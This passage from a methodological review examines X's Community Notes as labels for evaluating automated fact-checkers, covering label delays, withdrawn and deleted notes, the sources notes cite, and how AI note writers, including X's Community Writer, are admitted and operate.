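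A post's subject is also too coarse to account for which posts get labels. The propensity score can depend only on what the program can see, but whether X displays a note also depends on which raters came across it and whether they agreed. A false claim that one political side firmly believes may have a propensity close to zero. The single labeled example, if there is one, would then have to represent hundreds of unlabeled posts, and one mistaken note could distort everything the program learns about that claim.

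## How late labels arrive and how often they are withdrawn

Even the few posts that get a displayed note have no label when they first appear, which is when an automated fact-checker has to judge them. Contributors take hours to write a note, raters take more hours to decide on it, and the decision can change for two weeks. In a sample that ran to July 2024, X withdrew about three in ten of the notes it had displayed.

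### The parts of the delay

The wait for a usable label has several parts:

- The creation lag runs from the publication of a post to the writing of its first note.
- The rating lag runs from the writing of a note to its first decided status.
- X holds a Helpful note briefly before showing it under the post.
- Each release of the public files stops about 48 hours before X publishes it.
- A note's status locks two weeks after the contributor wrote the note, and until then it can change.

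The lock fixes a note's status after two weeks, even if that status is still "needs more ratings". X announced the lock in January 2023 and applied it to older notes as well, according to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025).

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, measured the first two lags on 30,791 English notes about health, written on 25,484 posts up to August 2025:

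| Share of cases that took no longer than this | Post to first note | First note to first decision |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.4 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 50% (the median) | 10.4 hours | 7.2 hours |
| 75% | 23.0 hours | 18.4 hours |
| 90% | 49.1 hours | 76.4 hours |

Wu and colleagues add the two medians to get a median time of 17.6 hours from post to decision. The sum is approximate, because the posts that take longest to get a note are not always the ones whose notes take longest to get a decision.

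The time from post to note creation used to be much longer. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found that it averaged 5.21 days during the pilot, 3.08 days after users across the United States could see notes, and 1.82 days in the four months after the worldwide launch in December 2022. The time from post to display fell less, from 2.85 days in the US phase to 2.23 days after the worldwide launch.

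Published figures for the delay range from 5 hours to nearly 3 days, partly because they measure different intervals and partly because some are medians and others are means:

| Interval | Notes studied | Median (hours) | Mean (hours) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post to first note | Health, to August 2025 | 10.4 | – | Wu and colleagues |
| Post to note | December 2022 to April 2023 | – | 44 | Chuai and colleagues, roll-out study |
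| Note to Helpful status | January 2023 to May 2025 | 6.2 | 21.7 | Razuvayevskaya and colleagues |
| Note to Helpful status | January 2021 to January 2025 | – | 26 | Mohammadi and colleagues |
| Note to Not Helpful status | January 2023 to May 2025 | 5.0 | 43.7 | Razuvayevskaya and colleagues |
| Post to first Helpful note | January 2023 to May 2025 | 15.3 | 65.7 | Razuvayevskaya and colleagues |
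| Post to display | December 2022 to April 2023 | – | 54 | Chuai and colleagues, roll-out study |

The mean lags are several times the medians because a few lags are extremely long and none can be shorter than zero. Notes become Helpful after a median of 6.2 hours but a mean of 21.7, and the median better describes a typical note. The lock limits the rating lag to two weeks, but the creation lag has no limit because a contributor can write a note on a post that is months old.

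Comparing means instead of medians can reverse a conclusion. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues conclude from the means that unhelpful notes take longer than helpful ones to reach their final status, but the median unhelpful note reaches it about an hour sooner. Raters apparently reject many notes quickly and take days to reject the rest.

If the average post waits 65.7 hours for a Helpful note and the average Helpful note spends 21.7 hours being rated, then about 44 hours, or two-thirds of the average delay, pass before anyone writes the note. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues grouped notes in three-hour steps by how old the post was when the note was written. They found that notes on older posts were less likely to become Helpful, and took longer when they did. Fewer contributors probably come across a post once most of its readers have moved on.

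### What the timing figures leave out

All the rating lags in the table exclude notes that never got a decision, which are the large majority (87.9% in the health data). The published medians therefore measure only how long a decision took when one came. A median across all notes would be undefined, because more than half never get a decision.

Researchers also measure the delay to different endpoints. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* measures the time from a note's earliest version to its first decision, even if that decision later changed. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues keep only notes with a decision at the lock, and measure the time until the note first entered its final status. The note on Jacqueline Kennedy became Helpful after about three hours and lost that status a day later. Under the rule in *How Human Feedback*, its rating lag is about three hours. Razuvayevskaya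 and colleagues' rule would drop it, unless raters restored its status before the lock.

Wack and colleagues avoided the problem in their study of vaccine posts by following every post for its first 24 hours and treating those without a Helpful note as not yet labeled. The rate at which posts received a Helpful note fell by about 23% with each step up their five-point scale of claim difficulty. Among posts that received one, notes on harder claims did not take significantly longer, so waiting longer would not add many labels for hard claims.

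The figures also predate November 2025, when X began using a scoring model that needs fewer ratings, so the rating lag has probably shrunk. The evidence from 2026 is indirect. Wack and Warren took 4,565 posts from early 2026 that had both a note and a user question to Grok, and compared when the first of each appeared. The note came first on 45.5% of them, and the median note came half an hour after the question. Contributors therefore start writing at about the time other users start to doubt a post, but Grok replies within seconds, while the note still has to collect ratings.

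Arora and colleagues searched Bluesky, a rival social network, for claims from X posts of 25 to 31 May 2026. They found 478 Bluesky posts that repeated such a claim before the note on X became Helpful. The median time from the Bluesky post to the note becoming Helpful was about 12.5 hours. The delay was typically slightly longer for the original X posts. This suggests a delay of roughly half a day in 2026, but probably overstates it, because a claim with a slow note has more time to be repeated on Bluesky.

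### How much of a post's life has passed

A 2026 study in *Nature Communications* by Chuai, Pilarski and others, cited by Arora and colleagues, found a median of 18.1 hours between a post's publication and the display of its note. The average post collects half of its reposts within 6.25 hours. The same study found that X had attached only 13.5% of Helpful notes by the time their posts had collected half of their reposts, as Mohammadi and colleagues report.

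In *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect that late notes still have on engagement. Between March and June 2023, they recorded the views, likes, replies and reposts of 40,074 posts every five minutes, starting when a contributor proposed a note. X attached a note to 6,753 of the posts. They compared each of these, over the 48 hours after its note appeared, with a combination of posts whose proposed notes never became Helpful, weighted so that its engagement followed the same path until the note appeared.

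Notes reduced later reposts by 45.7%, but reduced all reposts over the post's life by only 11.4%. The ratio of these figures shows how late the notes were. If a note cuts later reposts by 45.7% and this removes 11.4% of the total, later reposts must be about a quarter of the total (11.4 / 45.7). The other three-quarters came before the note. The same calculation for views (5.7% of the total, 14.0% of later views) gives 59% before the note. Slaughter and colleagues also divided the posts into four equal groups by their age when X attached the note:

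| Age of the post | Cut in later reposts | Cut in all reposts | Implied share of reposts before the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.4% | 24.7% | 50% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 43.3% | 11.9% | 73% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.4% | 4.2% | 89% |
| More than 47 hours | 1.5% | 0.03% | 98% |

The figure for the oldest posts is rough, because their notes had no reliable effect on reposts. The results come from averages in which very popular posts count most, and are consistent with a 2024 estimate by Renault and colleagues, also reported by Mohammadi and colleagues, that a post has reached 80% of its audience by the time its note appears.

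The roll-out study by Chuai and colleagues found no evidence that making notes public reduced engagement with misleading posts. After notes became visible across the United States, posts with a Helpful note lost 35.5% of their retweets relative to misleading posts without one. Posts whose notes called them "not misleading" lost 39.5% by the same comparison, even though Twitter displayed no notes under them, so something other than the notes probably caused the drop. Earlier research found that a typical tweet gets half of its views in 79.5 minutes, and the fastest note in the data appeared 80.2 minutes after its post.

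The two results are compatible. Slaughter and colleagues followed individual posts from the moment the note appeared, while the roll-out study compared total counts across groups of different posts, where an effect of about a tenth of a post's lifetime reposts is easy to miss.

### A timeline for one post

Suppose someone publishes a false claim about a vaccine at 09:00 on Monday 1 June 2026. If contributors and raters take the median times for health notes, and the note stays Helpful, the post gets its label on this schedule:

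| Date and time | Hours since the post | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June, 09:00 | 0 | The post appears |
| 1 June, 15:15 | 6.25 | The post has half of its reposts |
| 1 June, 19:24 | 10.4 | A contributor writes the first note |
| 2 June, 02:36 | 17.6 | The note becomes Helpful, and X shows it after a short hold |
| 4 June, 02:36 | 65.6 | The public files can first contain the Helpful status |
| 15 June, 19:24 | 346.4 | The status locks |
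| 17 June, 19:24 | 394.4 | The public files can first contain the locked status |

The public files come out once a day, so either status may take up to a day longer to reach a researcher. The label is stable enough for a benchmark after about 16 and a half days, 14 of which are spent waiting for the status to lock. In the health data, the slowest tenth of notes took 49.1 hours or more to write, and for a note that slow the total is at least 18 days. Faster AI-written notes, or earlier decisions under Laprevotte's rule, would make the first status arrive hours sooner but would hardly change when the label becomes stable.

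The lock applies to each note separately, so a post without a label may still get one. If a second contributor writes a note on 10 June, that note stays open until 24 June, and a contributor can write the first note on a post at any time. For labels on notes, a researcher can use a simpler rule and drop every note written in the 16 days before the release, because X may still change its status.

### What delay does to an evaluation

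A detector meant to warn readers early has to judge a post as soon as it appears, but the label it is tested against comes from a note written later. For example, a post at 09:00 might claim that a ferry accident has killed 30 people. At 14:00 the coastguard announces that everyone survived, and at 19:00 a contributor writes a note that links to the announcement. At 09:00 the best answer was that nobody could confirm the claim. If a test allows only "true" and "false", that answer counts as an error, and a guess of "false" with no evidence counts as correct.

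Such cases are probably common. Wu and colleagues found that the sharpest rises in the daily number of health posts with notes coincided with major health news. Evidence is most likely to arrive after the post when the claim is about a recent event. By contrast, an old falsehood about vaccines can be corrected with studies that have been online for years. A test builder can separate the two kinds of post by checking whether the pages a note links to are older than the post.

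Allowing the program to search the web solves one problem, but the program may then score well by looking up the answer. If the test takes place months later, the search may find the coastguard's announcement, a news story about the false report, or the note itself, which independent sites such as Birdwatch Archive republish. Replies under the post can also reveal the answer. Mohammadi and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 99.3% of misleading posts had a reply debunking them within two hours, while notes took 24.29 hours on average to appear.

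Researchers can limit the search to pages from before a chosen date. Wu and colleagues let their AI systems search only the period that was open to the note's human author. This cutoff is fair for comparing human and AI note writers, but it is too late for a test of early detection, because the median health post was already 10.4 hours old when its first note appeared. In such a test, the search should stop at the time of the post. Even then, a page with an early date may contain text that its publisher added later.

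Engagement counts can also leak the label. Some detectors use likes and reposts as clues, but a note cuts later reposts by almost half, so counts collected months later already reflect its effect. A program trained on those counts could learn to recognise posts whose growth slowed suddenly. It would then be detecting the note, which does not exist at hour zero.

Repeated claims cause a different kind of leak. Arora and colleagues grouped 961 English pairs of a post and a Helpful note, all from a single week, into 734 distinct claims. If a researcher splits such pairs at random into training and test sets, some claims will appear in both, and a program can pass by memorizing the correction. The team also checked 340 claims against Bluesky and found that 140 appeared there within about two weeks. Of these, 102 had at least one Bluesky post from after the note on X had become Helpful.

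In actual use, a system can legitimately find an existing note on a repeated claim, since the correction was available when the new post appeared. But a score that includes repeated claims mixes two skills, matching a post to a known correction and judging a new claim. A test can measure them separately by grouping posts by claim before splitting the data and reporting results for first appearances on their own.

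Old notes can also mislead a program that reuses them. Arora and colleagues point out that a note may describe conditions at the time of the post without saying when they ended. A note that correctly says "the bridge is open" in May can make a true post in July, saying the bridge is closed, look false.

Waiting for stable labels also makes the test older than the newest models. A benchmark built from posts of June 2026 cannot have all its locked labels before the middle of July, and cleaning and checking the data takes more time. Training data that run to the end of August may include the posts, the notes and the news coverage. Only models trained on data from before June avoid that risk, and they become outdated as developers release new ones. They also cannot judge posts about June's events without searching the web, and a search may turn up the notes.

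Using the first decision instead of the locked one shortens the wait for a label from weeks to days, but X will later withdraw many of the Helpful labels.

### Notes that lose Helpful status

Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 displayed notes in their study of stability, and 30.2% of the notes later lost Helpful status. A slightly smaller share of posts, 27.9% (9,828 of 35,265), lost every displayed note, because some posts had more than one.

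The odds that a note would disappear were about 18% higher for posts about politics than for other posts, and 17% higher for posts about health. They were 20% lower for posts about the economy, 31% lower for posts about science, and 26% lower for posts with images or video. Notes were also more likely to disappear from posts by verified users, older accounts and accounts with many followers, and they disappeared more often from posts by left-leaning authors than from posts by right-leaning ones. A dataset of locked labels will therefore contain fewer political and health claims, and fewer posts by left-leaning authors, than one built from first decisions.

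Chuai and colleagues then compared ratings in the four hours before and after X displayed each note, in 15-minute steps. The number of ratings jumped by 39.3% when the note appeared. The jump was 89.5% for notes that later lost their status and 17.3% for those that kept it. Most of the new ratings were favourable, and the surplus of "Helpful" over "Not Helpful" ratings grew more on the notes that later lost their status.

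A note can gain favourable ratings and still lose its status because of how X scores notes. The team estimated each rater's viewpoint from past ratings and compared it with that of the note's author. Raters with views similar to the author's gave 26.5% of the ratings in the eight-hour window, and their surplus of "Helpful" ratings rose after display. Raters with opposing views gave only 7.9%, and their ratings became more negative, especially on notes that later disappeared. When one side approves of a note and the other turns against it, the note's factor moves away from zero and its intercept falls.

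Chuai and colleagues tested this explanation by rerunning X's scoring program without the ratings that opposing raters gave after a note was displayed. Their copy of the program reproduced X's status for 99.8% of notes, so the test is a good guide to what X would have decided. Without those ratings, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. Opposing raters also became more negative towards notes that cited high-quality websites. The researchers conclude that notes disappear mainly because of polarized or strategic rating, and less because of poor quality.

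The evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Leaving out the people most likely to object would raise the score of a bad note as well as a good one, and nobody checked whether the notes that disappeared were accurate. Some notes may also disappear by chance, when a few favourable early ratings push a middling note over the threshold and later ratings bring it back down. Organised groups of raters can also change a note's status, but Chuai and colleagues could not tell individual bias, ordinary partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation apart.

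Withdrawal alone is therefore a poor reason to relabel a note as unhelpful or its post as true. Researchers can find most withdrawn notes in the status history, but not those that regained Helpful status before the lock. They can exclude the notes they find or put them in a separate category.

### Notes and posts that go missing

Waiting for labels to settle gives contributors more time to delete their notes. Deleted notes stay in the status history, so comparing it with the notes file shows roughly how many are gone. The roll-out study by Chuai and colleagues used files from April 2023 with 75,508 status histories but only 68,235 notes, which suggests that contributors had deleted nearly one note in ten.

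AI note writers can delete notes systematically. Miller and colleagues describe X's own system, the Community Writer, which monitors the ratings of its proposed notes in real time and deletes those that are unlikely to become Helpful. This spares raters some work, but it removes the texts of failed notes, which researchers need as negative examples. It also inflates success rates. If a program submits 100 notes, 10 become Helpful and it deletes 40 of the rest, the notes file holds 60 notes and the success rate appears to be 17%. Counting from the status history gives the correct 10%.

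Posts also disappear. The roll-out study could retrieve 39,268 of 45,664 posts with notes (86%), and 82.6% of those with a Helpful note. Chuai and colleagues considered the two rates similar, but with thousands of posts in each group, the difference is too large to be chance. Some users probably delete a post after a public correction. The remaining posts would then come disproportionately from people who ignored the note or disagreed with it.

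The losses are no smaller today. Arora and colleagues tried to retrieve the posts for 1,860 pairs of a post and a Helpful note from the last week of May 2026, and X returned the posts for 83.4% of the pairs. The missing posts may have been deleted, or their accounts may have become private.

Counts like these may understate the loss. Mohammadi and colleagues write that X removes deleted posts from its files, along with their notes and ratings, so later downloads contain no trace of them. This cannot be true of every missing post, since Arora and colleagues found notes for 280 posts that X no longer returned. But if X does this for some posts, researchers who start from a recent release cannot tell how many.

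The surest way to avoid losing a post's data is to save it as soon as a contributor writes a note on the post. Slaughter and colleagues did this by watching the public list of new notes and immediately fetching the data for each post. They could not know in advance which notes X would display, so they tracked about six posts for every one that ended up with a displayed note.

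## What notes cite, and notes that cite nothing

A fact-checking dataset needs evidence as well as verdicts, and researchers look for that evidence in the links that notes cite. Every displayed note marks its post as misleading, so a program that always answers "misleading" would get every verdict right on these posts. Testers can detect this only by checking the program's evidence, such as whether it found the page showing that a photo dates from 2019 or just guessed from the post's excited tone. A link also lets anyone who doubts a note open the page and see whether the writer read it correctly. Without one, they have to repeat the research.

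### The rules on sources

Human contributors have had to include a source since 17 October 2023, according to Engadget's *X now requires community fact checks to include sources* (2023). X said that notes with sources were easier to verify and much more likely to earn Helpful status. It had not required sources before because some good notes need none, such as a note that points to a detail in the post's own picture. Social Media Today reported that the form would prompt writers for a source but that some exceptions applied. X had no apparent guidelines on what kind of source to cite, so a link to a forum thread meets the requirement as well as a court ruling does.

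X's developer guide similarly requires AI note writers to include a source URL in each note, which must be 1 to 280 characters long. Some developers repeat the URL rule in their own instructions. For example, the prompt in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) requires at least one URL. Meta also requires a link in every note.

AI writers, like human writers, must also declare whether the source is trustworthy. The `trustworthySources` field stores this answer, which is only the writer's own opinion, so it is not useful as a measure of quality.

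Raters can also mark a note's sources as missing, unreliable or not supporting the note. These marks partly reflect what raters think of the publisher. Borenstein and colleagues compared ratings on 20,000 notes that each had at least 50 raters. Half of the notes linked to a professional fact-check. Raters were more likely to praise the sources of these notes, but also more likely to call them missing or unreliable, even though the link was there.

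### Notes without a link

The most recent published figure seems to be from Mohammadi and colleagues, who found a URL in 79.6% of English notes from January 2021 to January 2025. About one English note in five therefore cites nothing. In *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, Solovev and Pröllochs (2025) found links in a higher share, 88.66%, of 41,128 notes in all languages that were written between October 2022 and June 2023 and had at least one rating. X did not yet require a link at that time.

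The comparison suggests that X's rule has large exceptions. Borenstein and colleagues' counts imply that contributors wrote about 976,000 English notes up to early January 2025, about 199,000 of them without a link. By the end of 2023, contributors had written only about 400,000 notes in all languages. If 11.3% of those lacked a link, as in Solovev and Pröllochs's data, that is 45,000 notes, so at least 150,000 English notes without a link must date from after the rule. Notes that nobody rated may have lacked links more often, but if the rule had no exceptions, half of all notes up to the end of 2023 would have had to lack one to explain the 199,000.

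Many of the notes without links are probably "not misleading" notes, of which there were about 268,000 in English. A contributor who writes "NNN, this is obviously a joke" has nothing to cite. The share without a link is therefore probably well below a fifth among displayed notes, but nobody seems to have published that share or a breakdown by year or language. Researchers could calculate much of this, because Mohammadi and colleagues released the links they extracted from English notes along with the note IDs, which match those in X's status history.

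Raters prefer notes with links. Solovev and Pröllochs estimated that a link multiplies the odds of a "Helpful" vote by 2.70, the largest effect of any feature they studied. If 50% of raters would vote "Helpful" on a note without a link, 73% would do so on a comparable note with one. Their model adjusted for the note's length, wording and tone and for features of the post and its author, but not for whether the note called the post misleading, so some of the effect may come from "NNN" notes. Some may also come from careful writers, who add links and also write better notes.

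### What the links point to

Two research assistants sorted the links in Solovev and Pröllochs's data by type, and the team then estimated how each type affects the votes:

| Type of source | Share of links | Change in the odds of a "Helpful" vote |
|---|---|---|
| Media outlets | 50.1% | +17% |
| Public authorities | 18.3% | +20% |
| Social media posts | 14.0% | +39% |
| Scientific literature | 7.0% | −12% |
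| Encyclopedias | 5.8% | −2% |
| Professional fact-checkers | 3.3% | +41% |
| Other | 1.5% | – |

Raters prefer sources they can check quickly. A fact-check usually gives its verdict in the headline and a social media post takes seconds to read, but a scientific paper may be long, technical or behind a paywall. This is consistent with Wack and colleagues' finding that notes on hard claims receive fewer "Helpful" ratings. A dataset of displayed notes will therefore cite scientific evidence somewhat less often than the full set of notes contributors write.

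The most cited individual sites are X, Wikipedia and YouTube, all of which host user-generated content. In Mohammadi and colleagues' data, the fourth is web3antivirus.io, a cryptocurrency security site. It ranks so high because one bot-like account that flags cryptocurrency scams cited only that site. Anyone who counts sources by links should limit how much each contributor can add, so that one account's habit isn't mistaken for a common one.

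Kangur, Chakraborty and Sharma (2024), in *Who Checks the Checkers?*, examined the credibility of the sources cited in 544,995 notes written up to 27 January 2024. They looked up the political leaning of the 500 most cited sources on three websites that rate news outlets. For factual reliability they used one of the three, Media Bias/Fact Check, which bases its rating on how outlets have fared in fact-checks over the past five years. Only 182 sources had both ratings, and the team could score 155,016 notes, 28% of the total. Of these notes, 51.7% cited sources that were on average in the political center, 41.7% on the left and 6.6% on the right.

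The reliability scores are a bigger concern for dataset builders. In 28.7% of the scored notes, the average reliability of the cited sources was below "mostly factual". An outlet with a poor record can still publish an accurate page, but researchers cannot assume a page is sound just because a note cites it. Low-reliability sources were also relatively more common in notes that defended a post than in notes that disputed one, which is another reason not to treat a defence as proof that the post is true.

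Solovev and Pröllochs also used Media Bias/Fact Check and found that, among notes with a rated source, about 52% cited a left-leaning source and 13.6% a right-leaning one. These labels depend heavily on who assigns them. Media Bias/Fact Check puts the Associated Press and Snopes in its medium band for bias, while Mohammadi and colleagues, using ratings from Ad Fontes Media, found that most of the 30 most cited sites were neutral.

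Raters penalise partisan sources only slightly. A note that links to a highly biased site is about 7% less likely to get a "Helpful" vote than one that links to a site with little bias, a small effect compared with that of having a link at all. Solovev and Pröllochs found a larger penalty for left-leaning sources (3.8%) than for right-leaning ones (1.5%), but Kangur and colleagues found that raters agreed least with notes that cited right-wing sources. Kangur and colleagues compared raw agreement, while Solovev and Pröllochs adjusted for features of the note and the post, so the results may differ because each side's sources appear on different kinds of post.

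### Whether notes depend on professional fact-checkers

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that Meta would replace its fact-checking partners in the United States with community notes, calling the fact-checkers "too politically biased". The plan depends on volunteers being able to do the work without them. Borenstein and colleagues tested this by measuring how often note writers rely on professional fact-checks.

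They started from the 664,000 English notes that remained after they had removed "not misleading" notes and notes about advertising, spam and phishing. A program extracted every link and sorted it into one of 13 categories in four steps:

1. It compared the link's domain with a list of professional fact-checkers.
2. It searched the rest of the links for "fact-check" and similar wording in the address, which catches fact-checks in ordinary newspapers.
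3. It looked up the remaining domains in a list of the 100 most common ones, which the team had sorted by hand.
4. It passed whatever was left to the language model GPT-4.

This sorted 95% of the links. At least 5% of the notes linked to a professional fact-check. The share was 7% among Helpful notes and 1% among Not Helpful notes.

Borenstein and colleagues make an unsound comparison when they describe their figure as up to five times higher than earlier research had found. The earlier figure, 1.2%, comes from Kangur and colleagues, who found 12 fact-checking addresses among the 990 web addresses in their rated sources. They counted each address once, however many notes cited it, so the 1.2% reflects the variety of sources and not how often notes cite them. Solovev and Pröllochs's 3.3% of links is a better comparison, and it is not far from Borenstein and colleagues' 5% of notes.

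Notes are more likely to cite a fact-check when the post is part of a broader narrative or conspiracy theory. The team had GPT-4 identify such posts in a sample of 8,000 displayed notes, half with a fact-check link and half without. They accounted for 44% of the notes with a fact-check link and 22% of those without. On 100 pairs of posts and notes, the model's answers matched those of two human judges well (an F1 score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect).

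These percentages come from a sample in which half the notes cite a fact-check, whereas only 7% of all displayed notes do. Of 1,000 typical displayed notes, 70 would cite one and 930 would not. About 31 of the 70 and 205 of the 930 would concern a broader narrative or conspiracy theory. So roughly 13% of displayed notes on such narratives cite a fact-check, compared with 5% of the others. The difference is large, but about seven in eight displayed notes on such narratives still cite no fact-check.

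Dependence also varies by language. Stewart and colleagues searched their 671,358 notes for links to 185 organisations that the International Fact-Checking Network, a body that sets standards for the profession, had certified or was reassessing. They found such links in 3.2% of notes:

| Language | Notes citing a certified fact-checker | Helpful, among those notes | Helpful, among all notes |
|---|---|---|---|
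| Italian | 11.2% | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| Indonesian | 8.3% | 13.7% | 12.8% |
| French | 5.3% | 13.3% | 11.2% |
| English | 3.2% | 13.8% | 7.8% |
| Turkish | 2.1% | 26.0% | 16.5% |
| Japanese | 1.7% | 25.2% | 11.6% |
| Arabic | 1.4% | 18.8% | 7.3% |

The Arabic rate in the third column is based on only 32 notes and the Indonesian rate on 95. Most of the gap between the 3.2% for English and Borenstein and colleagues' 5% comes from what each team counted. Borenstein and colleagues left out "not misleading" notes and some others. If the notes they left out cite no fact-checks, 5% of 664,000 notes becomes 3.4% of all 976,000 English notes.

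Across all languages, 12.7% of notes that cited a certified fact-checker had Helpful status, compared with 8.1% of other notes. Part of this gap arises because the other notes include "not misleading" notes, which X never displays. If those were a fifth of the other notes, the rate among the remaining ones would be about 10%, and the gap would shrink from 4.6 points to about 2.6. Fact-checkers also choose claims they can settle, and notes on such claims might do well with any source.

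Stewart and colleagues conclude that notes rely minimally on professional fact-checkers overall, while Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful notes rely on them heavily. The data support a position between the two. Counting links captures only open citations of fact-checks, and misses the writer who reads a fact-check and cites the government statistics it led to. A study by the Spanish fact-checking site Maldita, reported by Poynter (2025), ranked fact-checkers among the three most cited sources in nearly 1.2 million notes from 2024, along with X posts and Wikipedia. Even so, most displayed notes cite sources other than fact-checkers, and volunteers can correct a misdated photo without help. The case for dependence is strongest for health, science and conspiracy theories, where volunteers would otherwise have to do slow research themselves.

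Note writers in small languages have fewer certified fact-checkers to cite. Among non-English notes that cite a certified fact-checker, 30.6% link to at least one that publishes mainly in another language. Only 23.9% of the Italian notes in this group cite an Italian organisation, while 93.7% of the Indonesian notes cite an Indonesian one. Twenty-four languages have a single certified organisation, and only 26.7% of certified organisations received no money from Meta in 2024. If some of these organisations close, note writers will lose sources, and researchers will lose the labels that are easiest to verify in those languages.

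Borrowing also makes the two kinds of label less independent. If a note's writer took the verdict from a fact-check, the agreement between the two is only weak confirmation of that verdict. Studies that compare contributors with professionals should exclude such notes, or at least report them separately.

### When a citation fails as evidence

If a researcher collects the linked page for every displayed note and asks a program to reach the note's verdict from it, the method can fail even when the note is accurate.

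A page that a note cites may no longer exist, or may have changed since the note was written. News sites remove or move articles, and a live casualty count may show a different number a week later. Nobody seems to have published the share of note links that are dead. Some writers link to a saved copy on a web archive instead, and two archive sites are among the 100 domains that notes cite most. Other links go through a shortening service, which hides their destination and may itself shut down. Kangur and colleagues replaced shortened and archived links with the original addresses, which helps in counting sources. The archived copy is better evidence because it preserves what the writer saw. A researcher who has only the original address can look for the archived copy closest to the time in the note's `createdAtMillis` field.

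The link may lead to another X post. Kangur and colleagues counted 60,168 citations of Twitter, including some to its help pages, and left them out of their credibility analysis because they could not access the posts. They assumed that any sources in those posts would resemble the other cited sources, which is doubtful, since people often cite a post because it contains the original video or the person's own words. Such a post can be excellent evidence, but it can disappear, and a program needs access to X to read it and may need to interpret video.

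In one of Borenstein and colleagues' examples, a post joked that the film director Rob Reiner had admitted to being on Jeffrey Epstein's client list. The note's writer pointed out that the image was altered and that the text did not appear on Reiner's timeline, and linked to his profile. No single page can prove that a post never existed, because Reiner could have deleted it. The timeline will also have changed by the time a program opens the profile.

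A working link can also support the note without settling the post's claim. The note on the post about election fraud in California links to Wikipedia's article on the 1984 presidential election, which shows that the post's map is old but contains nothing about fraud in 2020. A program that reads only this page and answers "not enough evidence" on the fraud claim is right, but its answer would be scored as wrong against a dataset that labels the whole post false. The note on the fireworks at Kai Cenat's setup has the same weakness, since its source is a local news report on the house fire.

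Raters can mark a note's sources as not supporting it, but this will not identify these cases, because the sources do support the notes. Test sets that give models the notes' links, as *CommunityFact* does, therefore have to determine which of a post's claims each linked page addresses.

A professional fact-check has the opposite problem as a source, because it reveals the answer. A contributor disputed a claim that Thailand would void its vaccine contract with Pfizer by linking to an Associated Press article whose address contains the words "fact-check". Another linked to a FactCheck.org page whose address begins "still-no-evidence-covid-19-vaccination-increases-cancer-risk". A program can get the answer from that address without opening the page. If it can search the web, it may also find the fact-check on its own and copy the verdict.

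Among 1,000 typical displayed notes, removing those that link to fact-checks would eliminate only 70 and reduce the share about broader narratives only from 23.5% to 22%. But a program that searches the web may still find a fact-check of a post whose note cites something else, so a tester also has to block fact-checking sites during the search. Borenstein and colleagues' list of domains and their search for "fact-check" in the address provide a starting point, though these will miss newspaper fact-checks whose addresses do not contain the phrase.

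## What changes when AI systems write the notes

Since September 2025, programs have been able to submit notes to X, and in June 2026 a single program run by X wrote 52% of the notes that reached Helpful status. AI writers add labels, some of which arrive sooner, but language models now write many of the reference answers that researchers use to test language models.

### The interface for AI writers

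X announced a public interface for AI note writers in July 2025, and Miller and colleagues report that the first AI writer was admitted on 2 September. A developer needs an X account that has a verified phone number and email address and does not already belong to a contributor. A program can use the interface to fetch candidate posts, have a draft note scored, submit and delete notes, and read the ratings on its own notes.

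A new program starts with trial notes that raters do not see. X admits it once its 50 most recent notes pass three automatic tests:

- At least 95% of the notes link to a page that loads.
- A classifier finds no harassment or abuse in at least 98% of them.
- ClaimOpinion, a model trained on past ratings, predicts that raters would like enough of them. At least 30% must score higher than the weakest fifth of past Helpful notes, and at most 30% may score as low as the weakest twentieth.

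None of these tests checks whether a note is true or whether the linked page supports it. Of 65 accounts that had started the process, 32 had published notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active.

After admission, X sets a daily limit based on the program's hit rate:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{Helpful} - \text{Not Helpful}}{\text{Helpful} + \text{Not Helpful} + \text{undecided}}$$

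A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. The two-week version of the rate ignores undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so writing about obscure posts does not lower a program's rate. Counted that way, 10.4% of human notes are Helpful and 9.0% are Not Helpful, and the difference is a hit rate of 1.4%. A program that did no better could submit about five notes a day.

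Human contributors can write about any post, but AI writers choose from four lists, or feeds, that X builds from users' requests and questions:

| Feed | What puts a post in it | Posts a day | Median age of the post | Share of posts with a human-written Helpful note that it contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests for a note, under the strictest criteria | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24.3% |
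| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 52.5% |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70.3% |
| XXL | One indirect sign of doubt, such as a reply asking Grok if the post is true | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73.4% |

Every program can use the Small feed. The Large and XL feeds require at least 100 notes, a hit rate of at least 5% and a Not Helpful rate of at most 10%. For the XXL feed, a program must also have earned at least 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes in the past 90 days.

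### How the Community Writer works

The largest user of the interface is the Community Writer, which X's own Community Notes team built and released as open-source software. It uses the same feeds, tests and limits as outside programs, and handles a post in five steps:

1. **Choosing.** The Notable Post Model estimates how likely a post is to get a Helpful note. It uses the post's content, engagement and language, and its author's history with Community Notes.
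2. **Drafting.** Two models research the post on the web and on X. One is Grok 4.20 and the other is CN Grok, a version with extra training on Community Notes data. Each writes up to three drafts or declines, and ClaimOpinion picks the best draft from each.
3. **Filtering.** A customised Grok model predicts whether raters would find the draft helpful. A second filter looks for mistakes that sank earlier notes, using 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures. If the post contains pictures or video, a third compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages.
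4. **Trying again.** The program returns after 45 minutes to posts that it first processed when they were very new. It also considers a revised note one hour and three hours after an unsuccessful one.
5. **Withdrawing.** Every 60 seconds, from the third rating onward, the Deletion Model estimates whether a note can still become Helpful, and the program deletes notes with poor prospects. Deleted notes still count against its limit.

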